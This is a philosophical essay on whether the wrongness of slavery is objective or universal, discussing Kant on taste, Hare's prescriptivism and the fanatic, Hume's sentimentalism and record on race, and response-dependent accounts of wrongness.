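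The listener can seriously think it a matter of taste and still object to what the stations play, because what a judgement is about is separate from what it rests on. A man may want there to be no litter on any beach, including beaches he will never visit, and his wanting this is still a fact about him. Hare drew a similar distinction. According to Burgess-Jackson, he regarded subjectivism as a theory about the nature of moral judgements and relativism as a moral position, and he thought people confused the two. A subjectivist about slavery can therefore condemn the Athenians, though she will have difficulty explaining to an Athenian why her feelings should count for more than his.

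In *The Critique of Judgement*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant describes a kind of judgement that rests on feeling but still makes a claim on other people's taste. He contrasts it with a man's remark that Canary wine is agreeable. The man doesn't mind being corrected to "it is agreeable to me", because he was only reporting a private pleasure. But Kant thinks it would be ridiculous for the same man to say that a building or a poem is "beautiful for me". If it merely pleases him, he should not call it beautiful. When he calls it beautiful, he demands that others take the same delight in it, and he says that people who don't share it lack taste.

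It would be natural to conclude that beauty must be a property of the building. Kant denies this. People speak as if it were, he says, but beauty is "apart from any reference to the feeling of the subject, nothing". He explains the claim on others in two stages:

- The pleasure is disinterested. The man does not stand to gain anything from the building, so he can find nothing peculiar to himself that would explain his pleasure, and he supposes that it rests on something everyone has.
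- What everyone has is imagination and understanding, the powers by which people come to know anything at all. In the experience of beauty these powers play freely together, without any definite concept to direct them, and the pleasure comes from their harmony.

Kant calls the result "subjective universality". "This rose is beautiful" is a judgement about one rose, but it is universal across people, since the speaker expects everyone who looks at the rose to feel as he does. "All roses have thorns" is universal in the ordinary way, because it covers every rose. Kant adds that a judgement with objective universal validity always has the subjective kind as well, since what holds of every object under a concept holds for everyone who uses the concept. The reverse doesn't hold, because the fact that a judgement claims everyone's assent implies nothing about the object.

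The lover of roses also cannot argue someone who disagrees with him into finding a rose beautiful, because no rule about petals or colours can oblige anyone to do so. People want to look for themselves. His judgement therefore "imputes" agreement to everyone. It does not "postulate" that everyone will agree, as a judgement backed by reasons could. Kant later says that no proof could "enforce the assent" that such a judgement demands.

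One may doubt that anyone is entitled to demand so much. Even if all human beings have imagination and understanding, it isn't obvious that the same rose should engage them in everyone, and Kant concedes that claims about beauty often meet with "a rude dismissal". He attributes many of these dismissals to people mistaking a private charm for beauty, which is hard to check. But his description of what people do when they call something beautiful is recognisable, and it is enough to show that one can demand everyone's agreement without supposing that those who disagree have missed an independent fact. In the numbered argument, the demand for agreement was supposed to come from the other person's false belief about how things are, but Kant's lover of roses makes the demand without ascribing any such belief to anyone.

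Kant thought moral judgements work differently. He says that judgements about the good are also valid for everyone, but through concepts, so people can give reasons for them. He would not have wanted the woman to defend her view of slavery the way she might defend her view of a rose.

### Hare's universal prescriptions

Hare agreed that morality is a matter for reason, but he did not think this required moral facts. In *How to Decide Moral Questions Rationally*, he complains that almost everyone mistakenly supposes that reason can only discover truths. On his view, universal prescriptivism, to call an act wrong is to prescribe that people avoid it in every case just like the one in question. The sentence "slavery is wrong" is therefore closer to the prescription "let nobody hold slaves" than to a factual statement such as "slaves were expensive".

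The requirement to prescribe universally makes it possible to reason about moral judgements. Hare says that if he were deciding only for himself, he might be happy to snatch food from other people's plates whenever he was stronger than they were. But he is not prepared to prescribe that everyone do this, including when he is the weaker one, so he cannot say that it is all right. In his best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from his *Freedom and Reason* (1963), A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. Hare has no argument against B if B says only "I will put A in prison". But if B says "I ought to put A in prison", he accepts a principle under which C should imprison him, and he is unlikely to want that. The argument applies even if B has no debts, because the principle still tells others to imprison him should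 he ever be in A's situation.

The same argument applies to a slaveholder. If he claims that he may own people, he must be ready to prescribe that others own him in any situation just like his slave's. He can avoid this by keeping his slaves without making any moral claim, and Hare accepts that people are free to do this.

None of this depends on how many people agree. Hare contrasts "wrong" with "red". A person who calls an object red in normal light, when everyone else says it isn't, has to admit that he has misused the word or that something is the matter with his eyes. A person who thinks it wrong to eat meat can go on thinking so even if nobody agrees with him, without having to admit that he has misunderstood the word or has a faulty moral sense. Vegetarians and pacifists in the West began as tiny minorities, and Hare thinks it would have been relativism to dismiss their views for that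 reason. The lone vegetarian prescribes what everyone is to do about meat, but he may not require them to share his opinion of it.

Hare also thought that belief in moral facts leads to relativism. If two people have opposite convictions about eating meat because one grew up in India and the other in the West, a philosopher who relies on moral intuition has no way to say which of them had the good upbringing. Hare concluded that this philosopher's theory does not differ in any important way from saying that the two people have different feelings. This seems too quick, because one of them could be right and the other wrong even if nobody can tell which.

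Hare worried about convictions held without argument, so he blamed the American Civil War on the certainty of both sides, neither of which would re-examine what it thought it knew about slavery. This makes the two sides sound equally in need of correction, which is strange because Hare himself had argued at length that slavery is wrong.

### Hare's case against slavery

Hare made that argument in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979). According to Liberties' *The Ps, the Qs, and the War*, he opened the paper by saying that he could condemn slavery with more feeling than most, "having in a manner of speaking been a slave". The Japanese army had captured him at the fall of Singapore in 1942, marched him up the River Kwai, and made him labour for eight months on the railway from Siam to Burma.

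Hare thought that universal prescribing leads to a form of utilitarianism. A person who prescribes for every position in a situation, without knowing or caring which is his own, must give equal weight to the equal preferences of everyone involved, and so must choose whatever best satisfies those preferences in total. Critics objected that such a theory could approve of slavery if keeping slaves ever produced the greatest total satisfaction. *Slaves and Citizens* (1985) summarises the case Hare invented to test this. In the imaginary land of Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all and uses no cruel punishments. On the neighbouring island of Camaica, people are free but poor, and they regularly try to become slaves in Juba.

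Hare accepts that it would be right not to abolish slavery in Juba, but he denies that we can conclude much about the real world from this. Given human nature, masters with such power would be unlikely to treat their slaves humanely, and the power would gradually corrupt them, which would cancel any advantage the system had. He thinks slavery is wrong because it would generally increase misery, not because it violates fundamental human rights. *Slavery and Utilitarianism*, a post by a doctoral student writing as natcphd (2013), quotes Hare as saying that utilitarianism is "exposed to the facts". A utilitarian cannot work out in advance that slavery is wrong whatever the world is like, and has to show from history that it produces misery.

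Hare thinks it a strength of the theory that its conclusions depend on the facts, but many people will think it a weakness. Mark Gubrud, a later contributor to the same online discussion, asks whether slavery would be acceptable if drugs, surgery or genetic engineering made the slaves happy. Hare's general answer to such cases is that our moral convictions come from an upbringing meant for the world as it is, so we should expect them to conflict with the theory's conclusions about fantastic examples and should not treat the conflict as a refutation. This is a fair point about fantastic examples. But someone who thinks that owning a person wrongs him even when he is content will say that Hare has condemned slavery for the wrong reason. Juba shows how the two views differ, because Hare's condemnation covers every slave society that is at all likely to exist but not every possible one.

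### The fanatic

Arguing from universal prescriptions works only on people who care what would happen to them under those prescriptions. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes a Nazi so committed to his cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew. A slaveholder who believes that people of a certain kind are fit only to be slaves could likewise treat like cases alike, sincerely accepting that he should be enslaved if he proved to be one of them.

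In 1963 Hare allowed that such a person, whom he called a fanatic, could escape the argument. The abolitionist prescribes that nobody hold slaves, the fanatic prescribes that anyone of the relevant kind be a slave, and neither contradicts himself. If there are also no moral facts, it is hard to see what the fanatic has got wrong.

Hare later tried to close this escape, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that an ideal is just another preference, and that its moral weight depends on how many people have it and how strongly. He also argued that the word "I" is partly prescriptive. To suppose that I am the slave is to take on the slave's wish to be free and give it the weight I would give a wish of my own. On this view, a fanatic who imagines himself enslaved but still favours slavery has not really put himself in the slave's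 place. If he lets his ideal override the stronger or more widespread wishes of others, he is a kind of egoist.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fanatic wants slavery to continue with a strength of 60, and each of his ten slaves wants it to end with a strength of 50. The total is 60 for slavery and 500 against, so anyone who weighs all the preferences equally must prescribe against it. But this verdict depends only on the totals. If the fanatic's preference had a strength of 501, the same person would have to prescribe in favour of slavery.

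He could also win with help from people who own no slaves. A thousand citizens who mildly enjoy living in a slaveholding society, each with a strength of 1, would together outweigh the ten slaves. Hare could avoid this by counting only preferences about a person's own experiences, but he left open the question of which preferences to count. He was probably right that fanatics as intense as the one with 501 are rare, but it is less clear that mildly contented citizens are rare.

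In his review of *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel rejects the claim that logic imposes this way of weighing preferences. He objects that there is more than one way to combine what a person would want in each position, and that maximising the total may not be the right choice even for an individual. He adds that someone looking for universal prescriptions could ask what any person in the situation would have reason to do. The answer might let people give extra weight to their own concerns, or count only some of the interests of others. These objections seem right, since a person can understand the word "ought" and still refuse to add up preferences, even if his moral theory may be a poor one.

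If Nagel is right about the fanatic, people can prescribe universally and still be irreconcilably opposed. If Hare is right, however, everyone who thinks morally with full information and a clear head will reach the same verdict on slavery. That would be a form of universal acceptance, but it would not make the wrongness of slavery objective in the strict sense, because the verdict would depend on what people want and how much they want it.

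### Four positions on slavery

In the grid below, "universal" means universal in scope, so a universal judgement covers every slaveholder, and "objective" is used in the strict sense. Someone who holds any of the views in the grid may or may not demand that others agree.

| | Covers every slaveholder | Covers only some slaveholders |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | A realist who holds that slavery is wrong in Athens and Virginia alike, whatever anyone thinks or feels | Someone who holds that slavery is wrong, whatever anyone thinks or feels, except where the captives would otherwise have been killed |
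| **Not objective** | A follower of Hare who prescribes that nobody hold slaves, and thinks no moral fact stands behind the prescription | Someone who holds that slavery is wrong only in societies that disapprove of it, and only because they do |

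## Hume on why cruelty is condemned

Kant thought that judgements of beauty rest on feeling and can still claim everyone's agreement, but he did not base moral judgements on feeling. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) had already done so in *A Treatise of Human Nature* and again in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume thought that cruelty is a vice because of how human beings respond to it, but that someone who calls a Roman master cruel is not just reporting a private dislike. Views that base moral judgement or moral truth on feelings such as sympathy and disapproval are known as sentimentalism.

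### From the victim's pain to hatred of the agent

Hume uses "sympathy" to mean the process by which one person comes to feel what another feels. In the section of the *Treatise* called *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he says that nobody perceives another person's pain directly. We see its causes or effects, infer the pain from them, and form an idea of it so lively that it becomes the feeling itself. He compares people to strings wound to the same tension, so that when one moves the others move too. His example is surgery, which was then done without anaesthetics. He says that even before an operation began, the sight of the instruments, the bandages and the irons being heated would fill him with pity and terror.

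If a spectator watches a master flog a slave, the process runs like this:

1. She sees the whip and hears the cries.
2. She infers that the slave is in pain, and sympathy gives her some share of it.
3. She traces the pain to the master, and his act to a lasting trait in him, a readiness to hurt people.
4. Her pity for the slave turns into hatred of the master.

The third step matters because Hume thinks we judge actions only as signs of character. The surgeon also causes terrible pain, but not from a trait that tends to harm people, so the patient's friends don't hate him for it.

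The last step comes from *Of goodness and benevolence*, a later section of the *Treatise*, where Hume says that anger and hatred are not always vices. A person who never felt them might be weak, and we even praise people whose anger is milder than most. But when these passions "rise up to cruelty", they become the most detested vice. The pity we feel for the victims "turns against the person guilty of it" and produces a stronger hatred than we feel on any other occasion.

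According to Hume, reason plays a large part in this process, because it establishes what happened, whether the blow was an accident, and what such conduct leads to. But knowing that flogging causes misery would not make people condemn it if they were indifferent to misery. Oedipus made a mistake of fact, since he did not know that the man he killed was his father. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he killed her. People who detest Nero feel something to which he had become hardened, rather than noticing some further relation between him and Agrippina that he had overlooked.

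He makes the same point about Cicero's speeches against the Roman governor Verres. A listener who felt no indignation could not learn from Cicero what the crime consisted in, or when it began to exist. Wilson's question about when it became true that slavery is wrong derives from Hume's question about when the crime began. Hume was arguing against philosophers who thought that reason alone discovers vice in the relations between things. He also told them that a sapling which outgrows and kills its parent tree stands in the same relations to it as Nero did to Agrippina, the mother he killed, yet nobody considers the sapling guilty of murder. This argument is weaker, since they could answer that Nero knew what he was doing and that his knowledge is one of the relevant relations.

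### Correcting for distance

Hume knew that sympathy varies a great deal. We feel more for acquaintances than for strangers, and more for our countrymen than for foreigners. Yet we think as well of a good character in China as of one in England. If moral judgement came from sympathy, we would expect it to vary in the same way.

Hume answers that we correct for our position, as we do with the senses. In the *Enquiry* he notes that an object seen from twice as far away casts a much smaller image on the eye, but nobody thinks it has shrunk. A man may likewise feel more affection for his own hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about. He doesn't conclude that the servant has the better character, because he knows how strongly he would admire Brutus if he knew him. When we blame a crime in a history book as much as one committed nearby recently, Hume says, we mean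 that the old crime would arouse equal disapproval if it were equally near. The woman who reads about a child in an Athenian silver mine may feel very little, but she can still judge the child's owner by what she would feel if she had known the child.

People judge character from a shared standpoint because they have to talk to each other. Their situations differ and keep changing. If each person called others good or bad according to how they affected him at the time, people would constantly contradict one another, and themselves nearly as often. So, to talk to each other, we form what Hume calls "some general inalterable standard". We set aside our own interests and take up the common point of view, which is that of the people who live and deal with the person we are judging, and ask how his character affects them. For a slaveholder, these people include his slaves.

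Hume admits that the correction is incomplete, because sometimes we correct only our language and our feelings don't change. He says the standard is still good enough for use "in company, in the pulpit, on the theatre, and in the schools".

The comparison with size helps to explain how a judgement can be steady while the feelings behind it vary, but it is imperfect. A tree has a measurable height, which explains how it looks from every distance. If the badness of cruelty consists in how it would strike us close up, nothing corresponds to that height, and one may ask why we should judge from close up. Hume's reason is practical, since people need a standpoint they can all share. That is a good reason for having one, but it doesn't settle whose interests should count. In a note to the *Enquiry*, Hume observes that we judge a statesman by the good he does his own country, ignoring the harm he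 does its enemies. By that rule, the Athenians could have admired a general for filling their slave market with captives. To condemn him, Hume needs the wider view he takes elsewhere in the book, on which the captives' misery counts too.

Some interpreters doubt that Hume's considered view involves correcting moral feelings. Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, starts with Hume's remark that we admire a benevolent man even in a dungeon, where he can help nobody. Hume explains this by habit. The mind passes automatically from a kind of trait to its usual effects, just as a man hanging high up in an iron cage pictures himself falling although he knows the cage will hold. Chamberlain argues that if habit works like this for every trait, we should approve of kindness in China exactly as much as kindness in England, so there is nothing to correct.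 Our other feelings about people, such as affection and resentment, do vary. He thinks that in the *Enquiry*, taking up the common point of view just means leaving those other feelings out when we speak.

Chamberlain grants that several passages of the *Treatise* seem to count against his reading. A sentence in the *Enquiry* is also awkward for it, since Hume says there that people censure or approve more vigorously the greater their "connexion with those who are injured or benefited". But on either reading, the verdict on a cruel master in Athens is as firm as the verdict on one in Virginia.

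### The language of morals

In the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume applies this to the words people use. When a man calls somebody his enemy or his rival, he speaks "the language of self-love" and expresses feelings that belong to his own situation. When he calls the same person vicious or depraved, he expresses feelings "in which, he expects, all his audience are to concur", so he must leave his private position and choose a point of view that others can share. A slave who says "my master is my enemy" describes a relationship between two people, but if he says "my master is cruel", he asks his listeners to look at how the man treats people and to respond as anyone would.

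Hume thinks that a feeling has to meet two requirements before it can support moral language. It must be common to all human beings, so that the same conduct gets the same response from "every man, or most men". It must also extend to all human beings, so that even the most distant person's conduct can arouse it. Avarice and ambition meet neither requirement. One man's rise doesn't satisfy another man's ambition, and an ambitious man has no interest in people too far away to help or hinder him. Only humanity, our concern for the happiness and misery of other people, meets both. This concern may be very weak, but Hume remarks that nobody would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement, and he thinks even so slight a preference is enough for a moral distinction to begin.

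His two requirements concern two different groups of people, those who judge and those who are open to judgement. With *j* for the judge and *x* for the person judged, his claim about cruelty is roughly:

for nearly every human *j* and for every human *x* (if *x* is cruel and *j* considers *x* from the common point of view, then *j* disapproves of *x*)

The part about *x* gives the condemnation universal scope. Hume says he soon feels repugnance when anyone describes to him tyrannical or barbarous behaviour "in any country or in any age of the world". The part about *j* is a limited form of universal acceptance, since it concerns how people would respond if they looked at the matter in a certain way.

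It is less clear what Hume means by saying that the speaker "expects" his audience to concur. If he means that the speaker predicts their agreement, then a moral judgement would go wrong whenever the audience rejected it. Yet someone who called Nero cruel in front of Nero's flatterers would have used the word "cruel" correctly, even though his prediction would have been false.

Or the speaker might be demanding that his audience agree, as Kant's lover of roses does. The words "are to concur" slightly support this reading. But Hume never explains what would entitle anyone to demand agreement, and he doesn't seem much interested in demanding it himself. If someone denies all moral distinctions, Hume advises leaving him alone, in the hope that he will come round "from mere weariness".

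Hume is probably best read as saying that sharing a standpoint is a condition of being understood. He says that without these general distinctions people could hardly make themselves intelligible to each other. "Cruel" is a public word, and a speaker who uses it only for people who have crossed him is misusing it. This requirement falls on the speaker, so Orlov could have met it in the Petersburg salon without implying that anyone who disagreed was dishonest. It does presuppose a good deal of actual agreement, because a language of praise and blame could not have developed if people's responses to cruelty had no consistent pattern. But a speaker can still make sense when a particular listener disagrees. So when the woman calls slaveholding cruel, she relies on a response she takes to be widespread among human beings, without having to require that her friends share her opinion.

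### Error, and its limits

On Hume's account, people can be wrong in their moral judgements in several ways, which Swain (1992) lists in *Passionate Objectivity*. A judge may mistake the motive behind an act. He may fail to sympathise with the people it affects, perhaps because he doesn't believe they are human beings like himself. He may exaggerate a friend's virtues or an enemy's vices, or misjudge a trait's usual effects. Swain notes that the whole human race could make this last mistake together.

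The *Enquiry* gives examples of communities that approved of something by mistake. The ancients admired the killing of tyrants, until experience showed that it made princes more suspicious and cruel. Many people have praised giving money to beggars, then thought worse of it when they saw that it encouraged idleness. Whatever one thinks of these verdicts, Hume clearly believed that general approval doesn't make a thing right. His account therefore makes the wrongness of slavery independent of what any individual or community thinks. It also gives a Roman slaveholder's judgement internal objectivity, provided that he has some humanity, because he can then be wrong about what his own humanity would condemn if he looked at the facts properly.

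One passage in the *Treatise* seems to contradict all this. Hume says that since a person cannot be mistaken about his own pleasure or pain, a character has just as much vice or virtue as each person places in it. Swain answers that although we can't be wrong about having the feeling, we can be wrong about the character we think we are responding to. This seems a fair way to reconcile the passage with the rest, though Hume could have been clearer.

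Hume says explicitly, however, that morality is not objective in the strict sense. The *Enquiry* begins by asking whether moral distinctions are the same for "every rational intelligent being" or depend on the constitution of the human species, and by the end Hume has concluded that they depend on our constitution. He says that the standard of truth and falsehood is so fixed that even God's will could not bend it, whereas the standard of virtue and vice comes from the nature God gave each kind of creature. He imagines a purely malicious being, which would delight in everything that makes people miserable and disapprove of whatever helps them. He imagines another that would care less about the ruin of nations than about the difference between two similar shades of a colour. Neither being need be mistaken about any fact. Hume doubts that any human has ever been purely malicious, and suspects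 that even Nero acted partly from fear and resentment.

This puts Hume in the same cell of the grid as Hare's follower, since both treat moral judgements as universal in scope but not objective. Hume has more to say against a human fanatic than Hare had in 1963, because he thinks that even a fanatic shares the feeling that leads others to condemn him.

### The sensible knave

Some people may still not be moved by the feeling. Near the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume describes a "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is a good general policy and that society could not survive without respect for property. The knave also notices that an occasional theft or broken promise would make him richer and do society no noticeable harm. So he generally follows the rule but takes advantage of all the exceptions.

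Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that convinces him. If his heart doesn't rebel at such maxims, he has already lost a considerable motive to virtue. Hume instead describes what the knave is missing. An honest man has peace of mind and can look back on his own conduct with satisfaction, and he often sees knaves give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputation for good. Even the knave who is never caught has traded a character he could respect for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

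Hume's answer to the knave will persuade only someone who already cares about being honest. If the knave replies that he enjoys the trinkets he gains and that his conscience doesn't trouble him, Hume has no further answer. Hume thinks that cheating is the only vice that even appears profitable. Kindness, he says, is pleasant to feel and makes other people wish us well. But a planter whose income was rising and whose neighbours admired him might have seen no disadvantage in being cruel to his slaves.

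The knave is still a knave and the planter is still cruel, and everyone else condemns them both. Hume's account therefore has universal scope, but it does not show that each person will have a motive to comply. Whether someone like the planter nevertheless has a normative reason to stop depends on the nature of reasons.

### Hume on ancient slavery

Hume condemned slavery in *Of the Populousness of Ancient Nations*, a 1752 essay on whether the ancient world held more people than the modern one, as many scholars then believed. Some of them argued that slavery had increased the ancient population, because masters would breed slaves as they bred cattle. Hume calls the comparison shocking, then uses it to argue the opposite. Near a great city it is cheaper to buy grown cattle than to rear them, so he reasons that Roman masters would have discouraged their slaves from having children and bought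 replacements from poorer provinces. His evidence includes the estate of Demosthenes' father, which had 52 slave craftsmen, all male, with no mention of wives or children.

Before he reaches the arithmetic, however, Hume condemns domestic slavery as more cruel and oppressive than subjection to any government. He says it also corrupts the masters, because every man of rank grows up a "petty tyrant" among people who have to flatter him. He adds that what remains of slavery in the American colonies would hardly make anyone wish to see more of it, and that people who have held such power since childhood usually show little humanity. In *Of goodness and benevolence*, he calls a man's character perfect, as far as others are concerned, if there is no relationship one would not wish to have with him. A Roman master fails this test, since few people would wish to be his slave.

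He also complains that some passionate friends of political liberty regret the loss of ancient slavery. They call living under a king slavery, yet would gladly put most of mankind under a master. *David Hume and the Politics of Slavery* treats this complaint as an early sign of the republican tradition's awkward relationship with slavery, and argues that the essay was about more than ancient population figures.

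The Roman evidence is a hard test for Hume's theory, because it shows ordinary people failing to respond to cruelty in front of them. Some Romans left old and sick slaves to starve on an island in the Tiber. Visitors to a house might find the porter in chains, which Hume takes as proof that Romans had "shaken off all sense of compassion" for slaves. The philosopher Seneca describes a man of disorderly habits whose neighbours could hear him having his servants whipped late in the evening, and Hume points out that Seneca was complaining about the hour rather than the whipping.

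If nearly everyone feels humanity, it is surprising that so many Romans felt none for their slaves, but Hume's theory can explain it. A master saw his slaves from the standpoint of his own interest, custom dulled whatever pity was left, and the people he talked to were mostly other masters. The common point of view required him to consider the people he affected most, and he did not. So the Romans were wrong by a standard they could apply, and no doubt did apply to cruelty against citizens. But the example also shows that conversation can reinforce a bad standard as well as a good one if it excludes the victims.

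### Creatures too weak to resist

A passage in the *Enquiry* raises a worse difficulty. Hume imagines a rational species living among us that is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them nothing in justice and they could have no property or rights against us. Our dealings with them would consist of "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

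This follows from his account of justice, which he regards as conventions that people keep up because everyone gains from them. Nobody gains from extending the conventions to creatures who can neither threaten nor bargain. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* describes the passage as one in which Hume considers a class of slaves whose interests these conventions need not take into account. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, finds that in the *Treatise* sympathy extends our concern to everyone within the scope of the rules of justice. Anyone outside their scope has to depend on other people's kindness.

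Hume does not say that any human beings are in this position. He says that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians were, and made Europeans throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His wording implies that the Europeans were mistaken. Slaves in general do not fit the description either, since they can resist. Hume mentions a Roman nobleman whom one of his slaves murdered in revenge, after which the authorities executed all 400 slaves in the house.

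This protection is uncomfortably limited, because Hume's theory forbids only cruelty to the imaginary creatures, who resemble Aristotle's natural slaves. On this theory, someone who owned them and treated them kindly would do them no injustice. Hume's account of justice does not include the view that it is wrong to own any rational being, however feeble. Hare's example of benevolent masters in Juba raised much the same problem.

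### The footnote and the Grenada letter

Hume's record on race is poor. In the 1750s he added a footnote to his essay "Of National Characters" in which he says he suspects black people of being naturally inferior to whites, and claims they have produced no arts, sciences or eminent individuals. He had heard of a learned black man in Jamaica, and compares him to a parrot that has picked up a few words. *Of Racist Philosophers and Ravens* (Gill, 2023) prints the footnote in full. Hume kept it through several editions and reworded its opening for the last one, published after his death, without changing the substance.

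Some of Hume's contemporaries knew better. Gill mentions that Francis Hutcheson, who influenced Hume greatly, condemned anti-black racism in the 1740s, and that James Beattie attacked the footnote in 1770. Quillette's *A Haven for Racists?* (2025) quotes Beattie's reply that nobody could reasonably expect a slave who may not learn to read, and who has no friend on earth, to become famous in Europe for genius. Hume himself uses this kind of explanation in most of the essay, where he traces differences between nations mainly to social causes, so he was wrong about black people by standards he applied to nearly everybody else.

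*David Hume and slavery*, a page from Edinburgh University's Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities, quotes Felix Waldmann, the scholar who found a letter Hume wrote to his patron, Lord Hertford, in March 1766. Waldmann says that Hume encouraged Hertford to buy a slave plantation in Grenada, and that the letter is the only surviving evidence of Hume's involvement in the slave trade. The University of Edinburgh took Hume's name off a tower in 2020 after protests about the footnote. Ashton and Hutton think the decision was unjust and defend Hume as a champion of tolerance and liberty. According to Quillette, they maintain that he was only passing on a message from an acquaintance in the letter.

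Even on their reading, Hume passed on the message, and he had already written that slavery tramples on human nature. His theory doesn't depend on his conduct. But he is an example of one of the errors on Swain's list, in which a false belief about what people are like weakens the sympathy one ought to feel for them. Swain describes a committed Nazi who doesn't see his victims as human beings like himself, and points out that this failure makes the Nazi no less reprehensible.

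### Whether this amounts to objectivity

Swain thinks that Hume's morality is objective even though it rests on feeling. If all human beings feared only rabbits and earthquakes, she says, they would agree about what was frightening, but being frightening would still not be an objective quality, because rabbits and earthquakes have nothing in common that causes the fear. Vices do have something in common that causes our disapproval, since they are all lasting traits of mind that generally harm or displease people. Disapproval therefore detects a real quality in the cruel man, just as the sensation of red detects whatever red things share.

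The argument shows that a moral judgement can be about the person judged rather than the judge, but not that it is objective in the strict sense. Hume's malicious being could detect the same quality in the cruel man, agree about all the harm he does, and admire him for it. Cruelty does harm regardless of anyone's attitude, but whether it is a vice seems to depend on how we respond to that harm. Swain leaves the metaphysical status of moral qualities open and suggests that Hume thought the issue unimportant. In his essay "The Sceptic", he remarks that dyers and painters would be no less esteemed if colours lay only in the eye.

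Other interpreters disagree about what the standard is. Chamberlain reports that Don Garrett and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord think it closely resembles the "true standard" by which, in Hume's view, a competent critic judges works of art. That would make moral judgement something people can do better or worse. Chamberlain also reports that Jacqueline Taylor thinks the *Treatise* asks us to imagine how a person affects those around him, but that the *Enquiry* drops this exercise and relies more on moral language and shared conversation. Chamberlain himself traces the shared standard to moral feelings that arise automatically in everyone. On his view, a Roman who felt nothing for a flogged slave is harder to explain, since the idea of a harmful trait should have been enough to make him disapprove.

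### Whether it explains what is wrong with cruelty

Baier admired Hume for treating cruelty as the worst vice, and thought his choice compared well with Kant's. She also asked how humane or cruel a morality is as a whole, including how it gets people to conform. Engstrom (2015) explains in *Reflection and Reason in Hume and Kant* that she compared how the two moralities apply this pressure, Hume's mainly by shaming people and Kant's by punishing them.

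*Hume on Sympathy and Cruelty* is a chapter that begins from Baier's remarks. It accepts that cruelty appalled Hume but doubts that his theory explains the offence to the victim. A follower of Kant would say that Hume lacks the principle that we must always treat a human being as an end and never merely as a means. The chapter considers this answer but concludes that Hume instead lacks an adequate account of the significance of our immediate, unreflective responses to suffering.

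The doubt is reasonable, because Hume counts as a fault any quality that makes a man "incommodious" to the people he lives with. His theory puts cruelty on the same list of faults as being dirty, though cruelty is much worse. He could reply that the theory doesn't require the spectator to give her own feelings as the reason flogging is wrong. If asked, she will point to the slave's back. Her feeling is about his pain, and the theory only explains why his pain matters to her.

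That reply would be enough if Hume had stopped there, but he also says that the immorality of an act "arises entirely from the sentiment of disapprobation" in those who contemplate it. The slave then has no special standing, except as the person whose pain prompts the disapproval. Hume explains well why people hate cruelty more than any other vice and expect others to hate it too. He says much less about why the slave has a complaint against his master that a bystander who pities him does not.

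## Whether slavery would stay wrong if our feelings changed

Suppose somebody puts a drug in the world's water supply that makes everyone approve of slavery but has no other effect. People remain as clever and well informed as before, and slaves suffer just as much. But the drug stops the last step in the process Hume described, so pity for a slave no longer turns into hatred of the master. If cruelty is a vice because of how human beings respond to it, the drug seems to have made slavery permissible.

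Most people find this absurd. According to *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2006), it is part of our notion of morality that slavery would remain immoral even if every person came to accept it. The objection to sentimentalism is that it implies the opposite. A simple sentimentalist formula shows how:

1. An act is wrong if and only if normal people, considering it from the common point of view, would disapprove of it.
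2. In the drugged world, normal people would not disapprove of slavery from the common point of view.
3. So in the drugged world, slavery is not wrong.

Philosophers call accounts like the one in step 1 response-dependent, because they define a property by how certain people would respond under certain conditions. Much depends on which people and conditions are chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives the absurd example of a theory that defines wrong acts as those that would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker early in the morning. The common point of view is a far better choice, but it does not block the argument. Hume could say that Roman masters were wrong by a standard they could apply, because they never looked at slavery from the slaves' side. That reply does not work for the drugged people, who do look at it from the slaves' side and still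 don't mind.

A sentimentalist might answer that drugged people are not normal, but they are if "normal" means typical, since everyone has drunk the water. If it means "responding as one ought to", the formula explains wrongness by another moral notion. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, discusses a similar case in which a change in the atmosphere leads people to approve of torture. He suggests counting only the responses people would have if fully informed, rational and benevolent. He thinks this would reduce the problem, but the verdict could still shift if it depended even partly on what people in the altered world were like.

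Some properties do depend on our feelings, even if it sounds absurd to say that slavery's wrongness does. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, gives the example of *The Simpsons*. If everyone's sense of humour changed so much that the programme could no longer amuse anybody, few people would insist that it was still funny. He thinks goodness works in the same way. He is disposed to value a lie that a friend told him, but he thinks the lie would not have been good if he had been disposed to take a stricter view of lying. He admits that people often tell him they don't share this intuition. A lie between friends is also an easy case for him, because many such lies could be judged good or bad, and it is much harder to say that the wrongness of working a child to death in a silver mine depends on our dispositions.

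### Fixing the standard to people as they are

People originally picked out heat by how it feels, and it turned out to be the motion of molecules. If everyone went numb tomorrow, stoves would still be hot, because "hot" refers to what our sensations in fact detect. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) lists a form of sentimentalism that treats moral feelings in a similar way, as a means of picking out what moral words refer to. This suggests a repair to the formula:

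An act in any world is wrong if and only if normal people *as they actually are* would disapprove of it from the common point of view.

Philosophers call this rigidifying the standard, because it keeps the standard the same whichever world the act takes place in. The table shows whether slavery in each world is wrong by our standard and by the drugged people's standard.

| | Slavery in our world | Slavery in the drugged world |
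|---|---|---|
| **Our standard** | Wrong | Wrong |
| **The drugged people's standard** | Not wrong | Not wrong |

Under the simple formula, we judge each world by the feelings of its own inhabitants, which gives the verdicts in the top left and bottom right. The repaired formula applies the top row to both worlds, so slavery stays wrong in the drugged one.

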